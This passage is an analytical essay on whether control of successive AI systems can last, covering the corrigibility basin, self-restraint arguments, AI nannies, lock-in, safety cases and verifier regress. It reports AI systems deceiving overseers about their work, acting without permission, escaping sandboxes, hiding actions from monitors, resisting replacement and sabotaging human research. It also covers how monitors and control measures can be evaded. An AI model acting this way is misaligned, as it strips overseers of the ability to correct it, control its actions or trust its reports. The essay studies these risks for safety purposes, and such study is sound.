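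Christiano envisions an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including those about the agent itself. It turns off when someone presses the off switch because the overseer wants it to. Omohundro had treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as an odd exception to his argument, but Christiano expects powerful AI systems typically to have such preferences. He contrasts them with an AI that has its own long-term values and accepts correction only to further them. That AI would have a reason to resist correction if its values differed even slightly from the overseer's, so a small mismatch that could be harmless in the first design can be disastrous in this one.

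Christiano admits that the argument is "not at all formal" and that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, so designers would have to make such changes unlikely. It also isn't obvious that a chain of corrigible systems would be a permanent solution. If people must keep noticing faults and approving repairs, their safety work continues, although with increasingly good help. Christiano does expect corrigible systems to become aligned in the end, and if they do, people's part of the work might eventually stop.

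### Near misses that drift away

The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen doubts that there is much of a basin. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he compares AI developers to the builders of a new type of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. They will soon find and fix the leaks, but the ship also has to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, and they can't reproduce those conditions on the lake. To prepare for them, the builders need a theory of waves, rust and stress to work out how the ocean differs from the lake.

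Gillen gives several examples of flaws in an apparently corrigible AI that might stay hidden until it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. For example, an AI might behave well because it consults an imagined overseer, but only when it believes the overseer knows more than it does. While the AI is less capable than people, this looks exactly like corrigibility. As it overtakes them, it consults the overseer less and less, and eventually not at all. This could happen even if each version copied the rule perfectly from the one before.

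The AI could be willing to report such a flaw and still fail to, because it, like its developers, has to guess how it will reason in the future. If developers see a symptom, they can train the AI until the symptom disappears, but this may only teach it to pass the test. Gillen therefore expects developers to fix the visible problems quickly but run out of evidence before they reach the important ones.

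A related argument compares misalignment to entropy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a warm pot in a cold room. There are far more ways for heat to be spread around the room than concentrated in the pot, so random motion cools the pot. An AI that follows its makers' intentions is also in a very specific state, which haphazard changes to its memory or internal settings are more likely to spoil than preserve. This is a good reason not to expect safety to persist by default. But a stove can keep the pot warm, and Christiano claims that a corrigible system would similarly act to preserve its own safety, though the analogy can't settle whether it would do enough.

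The overseer's preferences can drift as well. Suppose an AI answers a long series of questions honestly, but so persuasively that the overseer ends up with a bad value. An AI that defers to the overseer's present preferences will then help promote that value, and nothing will correct either of them. It could defer instead to what the overseer wanted before the conversation, but then it would also disregard changes of mind made for good reasons. Rules against manipulation help only if someone can specify how manipulation differs from explanation.

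Christiano answers part of this by arguing that it is easier to predict that people would object to being misled than to devise a way of misleading them, so an AI clever enough to deceive its overseer would also know that the overseer would object. These predictions should improve as AI gets smarter. Yudkowsky had worried that a system that seemed corrigible while less intelligent than people might later reconsider the same principle and behave in extreme ways. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being one more principle for it to reconsider.

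The point about prediction applies to errors of knowledge, which Tětek and colleagues found do not grow. It doesn't apply to Gillen's imagined overseer, because the AI in that example may know what people would say but no longer be guided by it. The reply to Yudkowsky would cover this case, but only if training can embed corrigibility deeply enough in a system's reasoning, which Gillen disputes.

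In the comments on Gillen's essay, a reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, where an AI has begun to run into a problem but is still willing to report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen with the imagined overseer, since the AI's view of how much people know might change gradually, but he thought most changes would be faster. For example, a person who notices that they don't endorse one of their habits usually realises it at once. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with narrow doubts long before the final break. Gillen accepted this as a decent comparison, with the developers acting like a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time.

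The disagreement is partly about speed, because developers have a chance to act if a system keeps reporting its doubts long after they first arise. Measurements of drift in current models are relevant, although those models are far weaker than the systems in dispute. Gillen thinks the approach is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining flaws that would pass every available test and judging how likely each one is, and he concedes that this method could lead him to overestimate the risk.

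### When the flaw is the thing inherited

If the first system has a bad goal, everything that makes goals durable also makes that goal hard for people to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their later attempts to change it. By its current standards, the correction is as unwelcome as the stamp-collecting rewrite was to the AI that wanted to end malaria. An agent that is supposed to learn human values over time can have a similar problem. If learning would change its utility function, it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

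The finding that a slightly wrong utility function does only limited and constant harm is little reassurance here, because it requires that the function never be far wrong about any possible history. A goal that leaves out human survival may match human wishes almost all the time but still be badly wrong about histories in which everyone dies, and a capable agent might bring about such a history.

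Current programs already pass simpler flaws on to their successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a self-improving system picked up an instruction to skip a security check. Its successors kept producing insecure code even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

Corrigibility is meant to avoid this by making openness to correction a trait that successors inherit. But the first system has to be corrigible, and a system that only appears to be so can pass on its real aims instead. *AI 2027*, a scenario a group of forecasters published in April 2025, illustrates the danger with a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. One of them, Agent-4, has aims its makers did not intend and sets out to align its successor to itself rather than to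 people. If its plan works, the successor inherits its aims faithfully, so the second premise of the induction holds, but people lose because the first premise was false. In one of the scenario's two endings, recounted in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain finds out that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

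## The case that the chain can be stopped

When OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, it also prevents the successor that Agent-4 was planning. A chain of AI systems ends when one of them does not build another, either because it prefers not to or because something stops it. A method of control has to cover only the systems that ever exist. If only three superintelligences are ever built, a method that controls all three is a permanent solution, even if it would have failed on a fourth.

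### The jungle economy

Gans's paperclip AI is an example of a system that prefers not to build another. It leaves a power-seeking AI switched off to protect its own resources. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans derives this decision from a model called a jungle economy, adapted from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. Nobody in this model needs to trade. A stronger agent takes whatever it wants from weaker ones without using up any resources, and the weaker agents cannot band together.

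Gans ranks humans by strength from 0 to 1 and adds one AI. If the AI is stronger than the strongest human and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything. But a newly activated paperclip AI has a strength of 0, and it must spend resources to become stronger. Let f(s) be the resources that a human of strength s holds, and c(y) the cost to the AI of reaching strength y. The AI can then take everything from the humans below y, which leaves it with

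- ∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

Suppose all humans hold the same amount and their resources add up to 1. If c(y) is y², the AI does best to stop at a strength of ½, where it takes half of everything, spends a quarter and keeps a quarter. If c(y) is only y²/4, each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so the AI goes to maximum strength and humans lose everything.

Up to this point the AI makes itself stronger. Gans then adds two assumptions:

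- **A1:** An AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
- **A2:** Gaining power requires capabilities for accumulating power.

Together they mean that the paperclip AI can become stronger only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. Gans defends this with the economic case for specialisation, which Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832. An AI devoted to one task should get better at it faster than an AI that also makes paperclips.

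In Gans's model, an agent that switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

- The AI's interests differ from the agent's.
- The AI wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker than the agent hold between them.
- The AI is stronger than the agent.

The agent then loses everything it has. These conditions don't require the agent to be human, so they can also apply to the paperclip AI. In Proposition 3, Gans proves that, under A1 and A2, no AI will switch on a power-accumulating AI unless it is one itself. A power-accumulating AI puts all the resources it can get into gaining more power. The paperclip AI has a strength of 0, so a rival with any strength can take its resources. It will therefore make no paperclips if it switches on the power-accumulating AI, but some if it doesn't.

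The paperclip AI does switch on research AIs, such as one that looks for ways to turn wood into metal for paperclips. These have no power, so it can withhold resources from them, and they have the same reason as their maker not to switch on an AI that specializes in power. The chain of successors can therefore continue in Gans's model, but none of the later systems can seize anything, so they have to trade for what they need and humans are no worse off. The argument requires research ability to be cleanly separable from power, which is hard to believe of a superintelligence. An AI that could turn wood into metal would probably also know a lot about making weapons.

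Gans also asks whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist a more convenient goal, such as gaining power and then handing over the proceeds. He thinks the problem would return. Once the specialist had done its job, it would have to switch itself off or stop growing. But it could never be certain that nobody would need it again, so it would have a reason to keep running and gaining power, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips.

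### Why an AI might fear its own upgrade

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions, which he calls contestable. He argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are equally good reasons for an AI to fear one. He allows that "fear" may be a metaphor, since an AI only has to act as if it were afraid.

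An AI may not avoid the danger by giving its successor the same goal. If the goal is "maximise the paperclips that *I* make", a successor with that goal becomes a competitor. Training the successor on the same reward signal doesn't solve the problem either, because a system can learn a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded for opening chests, each of which took a key. Keys were scarce in training, and the AI learned to collect them all. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

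A paperclip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal wire. If it trained a more capable successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting paperclips was more efficient and learn to value casting. The first AI would see this as a waste of metal. The same could happen if the AI retrained itself, so Salib's argument, unlike Gans's, covers many cases of direct self-modification.

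Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquired three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning its successors. It would pause if it recognised the danger before it could align its successors, but could continue without stopping if it learned alignment first. Salib expects recognising the danger to be the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can build one, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off temporarily once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

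Current systems are a poor test of this prediction. Yampolskiy points out that AI already helps with AI research, but Salib has in mind an agent that weighs every action against its own goals, and a system that does research because its makers tell it to may not be one. Salib also predicts only a pause, since an AI that solved alignment would have no further reason to wait. He hopes people would solve it first, while the AI was still no more capable than they were.

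### A dilemma

Gans's and Salib's arguments create a dilemma for anyone who thinks that control always fails. Consider a superintelligence that could build a more capable successor:

- If it could not control the successor, it has a reason not to build it, and the chain may end there.
- If it could control the successor, then it is false that control always fails.

Proponents of the regress argument can't simply assume that each system will build a more capable successor just because capability is useful. A successor is useful to its maker only if it does roughly what its maker wants, and proponents say nobody can ensure that.

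The dilemma protects humans less than it might seem to. A superintelligence that controls its successor may itself be out of human control. One that declines to build a successor may be equally dangerous, because its reason for declining is also a reason to prevent others from building one. In an interview with the podcast Triggernometry (2026), Yampolskiy said this could be a motive for killing people, who might otherwise create a competing superintelligence.

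An AI might also build a successor despite having a reason not to. In Gans's model, the specialist is certain to rob its maker, so the maker always refuses to build it. Suppose instead that an AI expects to make 10 million paperclips alone, 100 million with an obedient successor, and none if the successor turns on it. It would make more paperclips on average by building the successor if the chance of obedience were above 10 per cent. An AI that correctly put the chance at one half would build the successor and lose control of it half the time. If it had overestimated its ability to control the successor, it would lose control more often. If its makers were about to replace it, so that it expected to make only 1 million paperclips alone, a chance of just over 1 per cent would be enough.

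Rivals could change the calculation in the same way, since an AI that holds back may lose everything to one that doesn't. Salib thinks AI systems might escape such a race more easily than people do. They could show one another their code or, if they were identical copies, infer what the others would do from their own reasoning. There might also be only a handful of them. He adds that the race may be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the others show it too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building no matter what the other does. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt, but it still requires trust.

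Even a perfect agreement among AI systems would leave people free to build the next system. Salib suggests that AI systems might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, planting bugs in their code, damaging their hardware or feeding them false results. That would stop the chain, but AI systems would be sabotaging human projects without permission, and few people would say that AI was under control.

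A1 also excludes an AI that improves itself directly and can bind its later self to its original goals. Gans says that his paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible, and that if it is, the control problem returns. Salib's argument explains why an AI might fear retraining, but it is weaker for changes that leave the AI's goals alone. He accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement. However, he thinks that an AI might need to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice, and that a large enough increase in speed might itself alter the AI's priorities. An AI could become much more capable through small, cautious improvements of this kind without ever facing the decision that Gans describes.

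### A nanny for the planet

If self-restraint is unreliable, a powerful enough authority could impose a stop on everyone. Bostrom calls such an authority a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent rivals from arising. A world government or a dominant AI could be a singleton. Because it would have nobody to race against, it would not face the strongest pressure to build a successor before anyone knows how to control it.

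The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI for this role. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its instructions would include these:

- not to change its own goals, or rapidly change its own intelligence
- to prevent technologies that would stop it from doing its job
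- to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them
- to stay open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its instructions
- to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Under the last instruction, Goertzel's nanny postpones the next link in the chain. He considers a permanent restriction on technology undesirable and wants the nanny to give people time to work out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. When asked what happens after the 200 years, he replied, "I have no effing idea, and that's the whole point." His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent such an AI forever.

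Goertzel thinks the nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps its goals while repeatedly making itself more intelligent, because the nanny would hardly change. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence.

Both could be right, because they address different difficulties. An AI that stays the same avoids the problem of successors, but it still has to be safe on the day it takes charge. Goertzel admits that nobody could specify its goals perfectly and that it might misinterpret the instruction to listen to corrections, but he defends the nanny as less dangerous than the alternatives. Someone who believes that people cannot control even the first superintelligence has no reason to agree, because the plan starts by giving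 a somewhat superhuman AI control of the world.

### Could a stop last a million years?

A stop meant to be permanent also has to survive bugs, gradual changes in its enforcers' goals, and attacks. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that this is feasible. They claim that an institution with AI systems roughly as capable as humans could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

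The institution would first have to remember its goals. It could store them as entire minds, human or artificial, that future staff could question about unforeseen cases. Copies in many places would protect these minds against local accidents, and error-correcting codes would protect them against damaged bits. The institution can also protect its computations by running each part on several machines and using the most common answer. Keeping the overall chance of error constant in a calculation of w steps takes a number of steps proportional to w × log w, so the extra work per step grows slowly as calculations get longer.

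Stored goals are useless if the goals of the AI systems that carry them out gradually drift. Ellen and Landry objected that a system that learns has no fixed original to restore. Finnveden and his co-authors can answer this objection because their institution would keep an original. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of an AI that had never had a chance to drift, brief it, and ask for its judgement. Because the briefing might be misleading, the institution could brief several copies differently and let them argue. It could also decide by majority vote. If each of three copies were independently wrong one time in ten, the majority would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help with an error that all the copies share, such as a flaw in the original.

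The remaining threat is from outside. The argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, so it could run enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and prevent anyone from building a rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident in their claims about storage and defence but less sure about alignment and drift. If new knowledge kept threatening the institution's values, it could forbid the relevant research or, in the extreme, halt all technological progress. Halting progress would make the institution more stable but might prevent it from leaving Earth before the expanding Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

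This is a serious challenge to the idea that control must decay with time. But it assumes that people will eventually align an AI, so it does little to answer anyone who doubts that they can. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has solved alignment yet, but suspect that enough time and effort would produce a solution.

The same machinery would preserve a bad settlement just as well. On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy said that people living under a human dictator can look forward to the dictator's death, whereas an AI dictatorship would keep its values forever. Death may be less of a safeguard than this implies. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Coups and uprisings also remove dictators, but they depend on soldiers and officials who can change sides, and loyal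 AI systems could replace those people.

A less frightening design would lock in very little. An institution could resist all changes except those that came from, say, democratic votes or moral reflection. It could also begin with a few decades of stability and extend that period as people became surer of what they wanted. This makes mistakes correctable, but a future majority could also vote to lift the ban on building a more powerful AI. An arrangement that leaves every question open to correction can't guarantee that the ban will last.

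### Stopping before the first superintelligence

Yampolskiy's solution is not to start the chain. He told Triggernometry that people should build narrow systems, such as an AI for curing one type of cancer, and not build general superintelligence. He thinks the United States and China could agree on this. When the interviewer Konstantin Kisin objected that China would build it anyway, Yampolskiy answered that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

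If every government believed Yampolskiy, the race would be a stag hunt, because no country would want to win it alone. Kisin replied that AI will give its owners a military advantage before it becomes uncontrollable. Yampolskiy agreed, but said the time between the two would be short. A government that thought it could stop just before the dangerous point would still have a reason to race up to it.

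The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives a more detailed plan. He wants to "close the gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties could remain useful tools under human control. He would mainly rely on a hard cap on the computing power anyone may use to train or run an AI. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, he thinks governments could enforce the cap through the supply chain and through security features in the chips themselves. He would add strict legal liability for the makers of the most dangerous systems and, later, international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

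Aguirre would allow people to lift the ban on superintelligence later, once they had the scientific understanding and the institutions to build it safely. Yampolskiy can't allow this, because he believes that control is impossible and that more research will not change that. If he is right, the ban must last as long as anyone can build a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy told Triggernometry in April 2026 that the US federal government wanted to accelerate AI development. He also said that Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic was on record as willing to pause if others slowed down.

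### Who enforces a ban for ever?

A ban avoids the worst feature of the regress, which is that people trying to control a chain of superintelligences face an opponent that becomes more capable with each generation. The opponents of a ban's enforcers are other people. Enforcers can inspect a suspicious data centre and shut it down before it finishes training anything, so many violations would be repairable, and only one that produced an uncontrollable superintelligence would be irreversible.

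But the work might still get harder. Goertzel argues that technological progress lets people do more damage with less money, education and intelligence. Applied to AI, this means a computing cap that is safe today may be too high once researchers find more efficient methods. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and might eventually have to regulate home computers. Aguirre hopes that AI tools will help people govern more powerful AI, but the same tools could help someone design a forbidden system.

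People would also have to be willing to stop. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argues that people should not build strong AI unless they can show it to be reliably stable and obedient. He would welcome an indefinite postponement, but says that history gives little reason to count on one, because the machines would give their creators immense power and arms races are hard to resist. Even a small chance of failure each year matters when a postponement has to last indefinitely.

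A ban that people enforce is therefore not a permanent solution, since it always needs more work. One way to end the work would be to give it to AI systems like those Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. Their examples of goals worth preserving include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. People would then rely on AI forever to protect them from AI that nobody can control, which looks self-defeating, but the enforcers would not have to be superintelligent. Yampolskiy's strongest claim is that nobody can indefinitely control something *smarter* than themselves. An inspector with human-level intelligence is not obviously smarter than the people controlling it, although millions of such inspectors working together might be. His point about complex software applies either way, because the inspectors would have bugs that somebody would have to keep finding and fixing.

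## The case that safety is continuing upkeep

Engineers never stop finding and fixing faults in aircraft, yet few people conclude that safe flight is impossible. Some critics of the regress argument take a similar view of controlling a superintelligence. They do not count on a permanent solution, but they deny that the work is hopeless without one.

### Doubts about a final answer

The AI researcher Stephen Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, allows that AI safety might have a once-and-for-all solution, but he thinks it would be very hard to achieve. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which he means AI powerful enough to do catastrophic damage. To end the danger, he argues, whoever controls such AI would have to meet five requirements:

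- **Exclusivity:** they keep out anyone who would use the AI to cause havoc.
- **Benevolence:** they try to secure a good future.
- **Stability:** nobody overthrows them, and they do not become corrupt.
- **Alignment:** their AI systems do not themselves cause major risks.
- **Resilience:** they can respond to disasters and survive them.

Alignment is the only condition that AI engineers could meet by themselves, and a terrorist with a perfectly obedient AI would also meet it. The other conditions are largely political, and no institution has secured them permanently. Casper's example of a long-lived government, the Republic of Venice, lasted 1,100 years but changed a great deal in that time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would reply that an institution run by AI systems need not decay as human governments do. But their institution starts with uncontested power and aligned AI, and Casper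 expects both to be hard to achieve.

He therefore treats lasting safety largely as a governance problem. Besides research that makes safe AI easier to build, he wants regulators and auditors who make unsafe AI harder to build, and governments that can quickly stop a firm from doing something dangerous. A quick response helps only if some time passes between the creation of a dangerous AI and the disaster. Casper thinks there might be a decent amount of time, because an AI would face many of the same obstacles as companies and countries that try to gain influence over the world. This argument is less convincing for a superintelligence than for systems that only somewhat exceed human abilities.

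A reader commented on the post that the problem is wider than AI, because any technology that makes irreversible destruction easier poses it too. In this reader's view, solving alignment would provide an unknown amount of time before the next danger, and more time would leave more room for political change. Upkeep generally works this way, since each repair only has to last until the next one.

The online essay *Non-termination* goes further and calls the search for a final state a category error. It argues that mathematics, law and science keep adapting and branching without ever concluding, and that AI is part of a system of the same kind. It predicts that safeguards will therefore decay as the system adapts around them. For example, human approval will become a ritual, and monitoring systems will learn to cooperate with whatever they monitor. The essay also says that observing durable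 alignment mechanisms that maintain themselves and need no ongoing adaptation would weaken its claim. An inherited property would be such a mechanism, if anyone managed to build a system that had one.

Most of the evidence the author expects, such as alignment methods that need constant revision, would also appear in a young field on its way to a final answer. An activity can also be endless while particular problems within it stay solved. Mathematicians will never run out of work, for example, but Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has needed no revision for more than two thousand years.

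Sawsan Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, starts from impossibility results much like Yampolskiy's, including his "Disobey!" paradox. Haider argues that people can never have complete control, which would mean fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every situation. Haider therefore proposes giving up on perfect containment and accepting methods with "a small but non-zero error rate". Overseers would monitor the running system for departures from expected behaviour and correct them before they escalate. Formal verification would still be useful as partial evidence.

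Haider gives no figure for an acceptable error rate, though the disagreement with Yampolskiy depends on it. If a single error can be fatal, an error rate of one in a million may be too high for a system that makes millions of decisions.

### Making only the next system safe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers a more hopeful version, in which nobody needs a method for the whole chain of successors. People need a superintelligence that is safe enough to help them with the next one. He counts the alignment problem as solved if people achieve all of the following:

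- **Safety:** they avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet.
- **Benefits:** they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- **Creation:** they build superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation:** they become able to draw on those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.

The agents needn't be the most capable ones possible. Carlsmith also describes five stricter standards that his definition does not include:

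| Standard | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People could safely build and use even the most capable AI agents that are possible. |
| Fully competitive safety | They could do so while keeping pace with extremely careless developers. |
| Permanent safety | They would be secure from a loss of control for ever. |
| Near-term safety | They would avoid a loss of control for roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligences. |
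| Complete alignment | The AI would fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. |

Carlsmith thinks that people who seek permanent safety are trying to "grip too hard" and to control too much of the future. More surprisingly, his definition of solving the problem also leaves out near-term safety, so a laboratory could meet it and lose control a week later to a competitor's AI. He accepts this and says that such a solution is not enough on its own.

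Under this modest definition, people could solve the problem even if the regress argument's conclusion were true. Carlsmith hopes that a safe superintelligence could then help people design its successor and make it safe, deal with reckless competitors, and decide whether to go on at all. It might also report that it could find no safe way to build anything more capable. Carlsmith points out that if it tried its hardest and failed, humans working alone would not have done better.

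The argument by induction depends on a property that every system passes on. Carlsmith's argument requires less, because people can reconsider at each step. But he grants that the helpers must want to keep later systems safe and useful, which he describes using Christiano's idea of a basin, so Gillen's doubts about the basin apply here too. A helper with a hidden flaw might give good advice about several successors and bad advice about the one that matters most, and even an honest warning is useful only if people are able to stop.

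### A safety case for each generation

A developer who proceeds one system at a time has to judge safety again for each system. Other industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that apply the idea to training. A developer would make a safety case before a frontier model goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its actions. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, describes guidelines on alignment, containment and monitoring. For a particular training run, they amount to showing roughly that:

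- the training does not reward the model for cheating, and its good behaviour in tests is not just a result of recognising the tests
- the model cannot get out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which it trains, even when testers attack the sandbox with partly trained versions of frontier models
- if the model misbehaves anyway, monitors will notice, alert a person on call and pause the run before it does harm.

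In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi lists further elements, such as a record of dissenting views, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

A safety case expires because its evidence concerns a particular model in particular surroundings. If one model fails to escape from a sandbox, a more capable one may still succeed. Good behaviour may not carry over to a newer model either. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. The newer model also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

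Evidence that a model is safe can go out of date even if no new model replaces it. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, EU rules commit OpenAI to reconsidering the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or connecting it to new software increases the risk.

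OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls such cases an "aspirational north star". Zvi doubts that following every guideline would produce an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One reason for doubt is that an AI, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it recognises an inspection.

### Failures that people can repair

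Premise 2 of the regress argument has a parallel in medicine. A vaccine that works against this year's influenza may not work against next year's, because the virus changes. Laboratories keep updating the vaccine, and few people call vaccination futile for that reason.

Computer security also needs continuing upkeep. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models, had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Upkeep can also fail through neglect after a repair has been written. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in its source code in February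 but had not released a new version, so the repair had not reached users.

Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI safety, also found a weakness that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the repairs.

Upkeep works in both fields because after most failures someone is left to fix the problem. When one patient dies, doctors can learn from the death and treat the next patient better. Yampolskiy objects that people may not get a second chance with a superintelligence, so they would need his perpetual safety machine. OpenAI made the related point in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that with a possible existential risk "we can't just be reactive".

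Defenders of upkeep can reply that developers have some choice about when failures happen and how much damage they do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving a model from sandboxed research to practical use by OpenAI's employees, and then to use by outsiders. The model must pass a safety review before each move and has no live internet access during training. The aim is for failures to happen while the model has access to very little. OpenAI tightened these controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

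Developers could also limit capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These limits could loosen as safeguards improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It also argues for limits on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

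To slow the succession of models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that only six more generations might separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the capabilities that worry him. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six 90-day waits about a year and a half. Nobody knows how long the safety work on such systems would take, so even the longer period might be too short.

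These measures make recovery from a failure more likely if it happens while the system's capabilities and access are still limited, and if somebody notices it. A flaw that stays hidden until the system has wide access would get through every review. Stages and waiting periods also do little against the decay that *Non-termination* predicts, because oversight that slowly turns into ritual may produce no single failure to repair. Even if each generation is less risky than the one before, some risk remains at every step.

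### When the maintainers fall behind

Unlike viruses and compression tools, which do not understand the people who work on them, a superintelligence would understand its maintainers better than they understood it. OpenAI already finds that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

One solution is to let AI systems do the upkeep. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Carlsmith warns that AI systems can more easily sabotage a laboratory's security if they already do most of its security work. As people hand over more of the work, they depend more on having chosen trustworthy systems.

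The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that aligned AI systems can stay ahead of misaligned ones and that, with good monitoring, people can remain in charge of both. Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, objects that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Zvi thinks every other plan he knows of, except not building superintelligence, either ends with AI in charge or is at least as bad.

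Carlsmith imagines people who delegate a great deal to honest AI assistants but still try to understand their situation and make real choices. He leaves open whether people should eventually hand over everything, and he does not count a voluntary handover as a loss of control. But if AI systems took over all the upkeep and did it well forever, that would be a permanent solution, which defenders of upkeep said they did not need.

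People who want to keep doing part of the safety work need tasks they can still do when they no longer understand the system. In OpenAI's monitoring, for example, automated investigators examine suspicious activity and pass likely violations of critical security boundaries to human teams. The teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They can do this even if they can't work out what the model was doing, because that uncertainty is reason enough to pause. But as models become more capable, people will be able to clear fewer alerts in half an hour. The teams will then have to pause more activity or rely on another AI's assessment that it is safe.

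## Whether a system can verify its successor

An AI used to assess the safety of another AI must itself be checked, and so must whatever checks it. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, applies this regress of verifiers to everything that can check a proof or a program, from a single mathematician to a superintelligence.

### Checking the checkers

Checkers often miss errors. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and counts of software bugs that range from about 2 to 50 per thousand lines of code. A program that verifies others can't reliably verify itself, because the bug that makes it unreliable may also make it report that it is correct. The chain of verifiers usually ends with a human, whose workings nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking makes an error less likely but never rules it out.

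Suppose each checker misses an error one time in ten, independently of the others. Two checkers will both miss it one time in a hundred, and six will all miss it one time in a million. Adding checkers never brings the risk to zero, but someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk can stop at six. Yampolskiy agrees, and writes that probabilistic verification should give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". He applies the same reasoning to his own paper, which he describes as "not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

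This is too optimistic in one respect. Extra checkers don't help with a mistake they all share, any more than extra votes from copies of the same AI do, and AI checkers with similar training could easily have the same blind spots.

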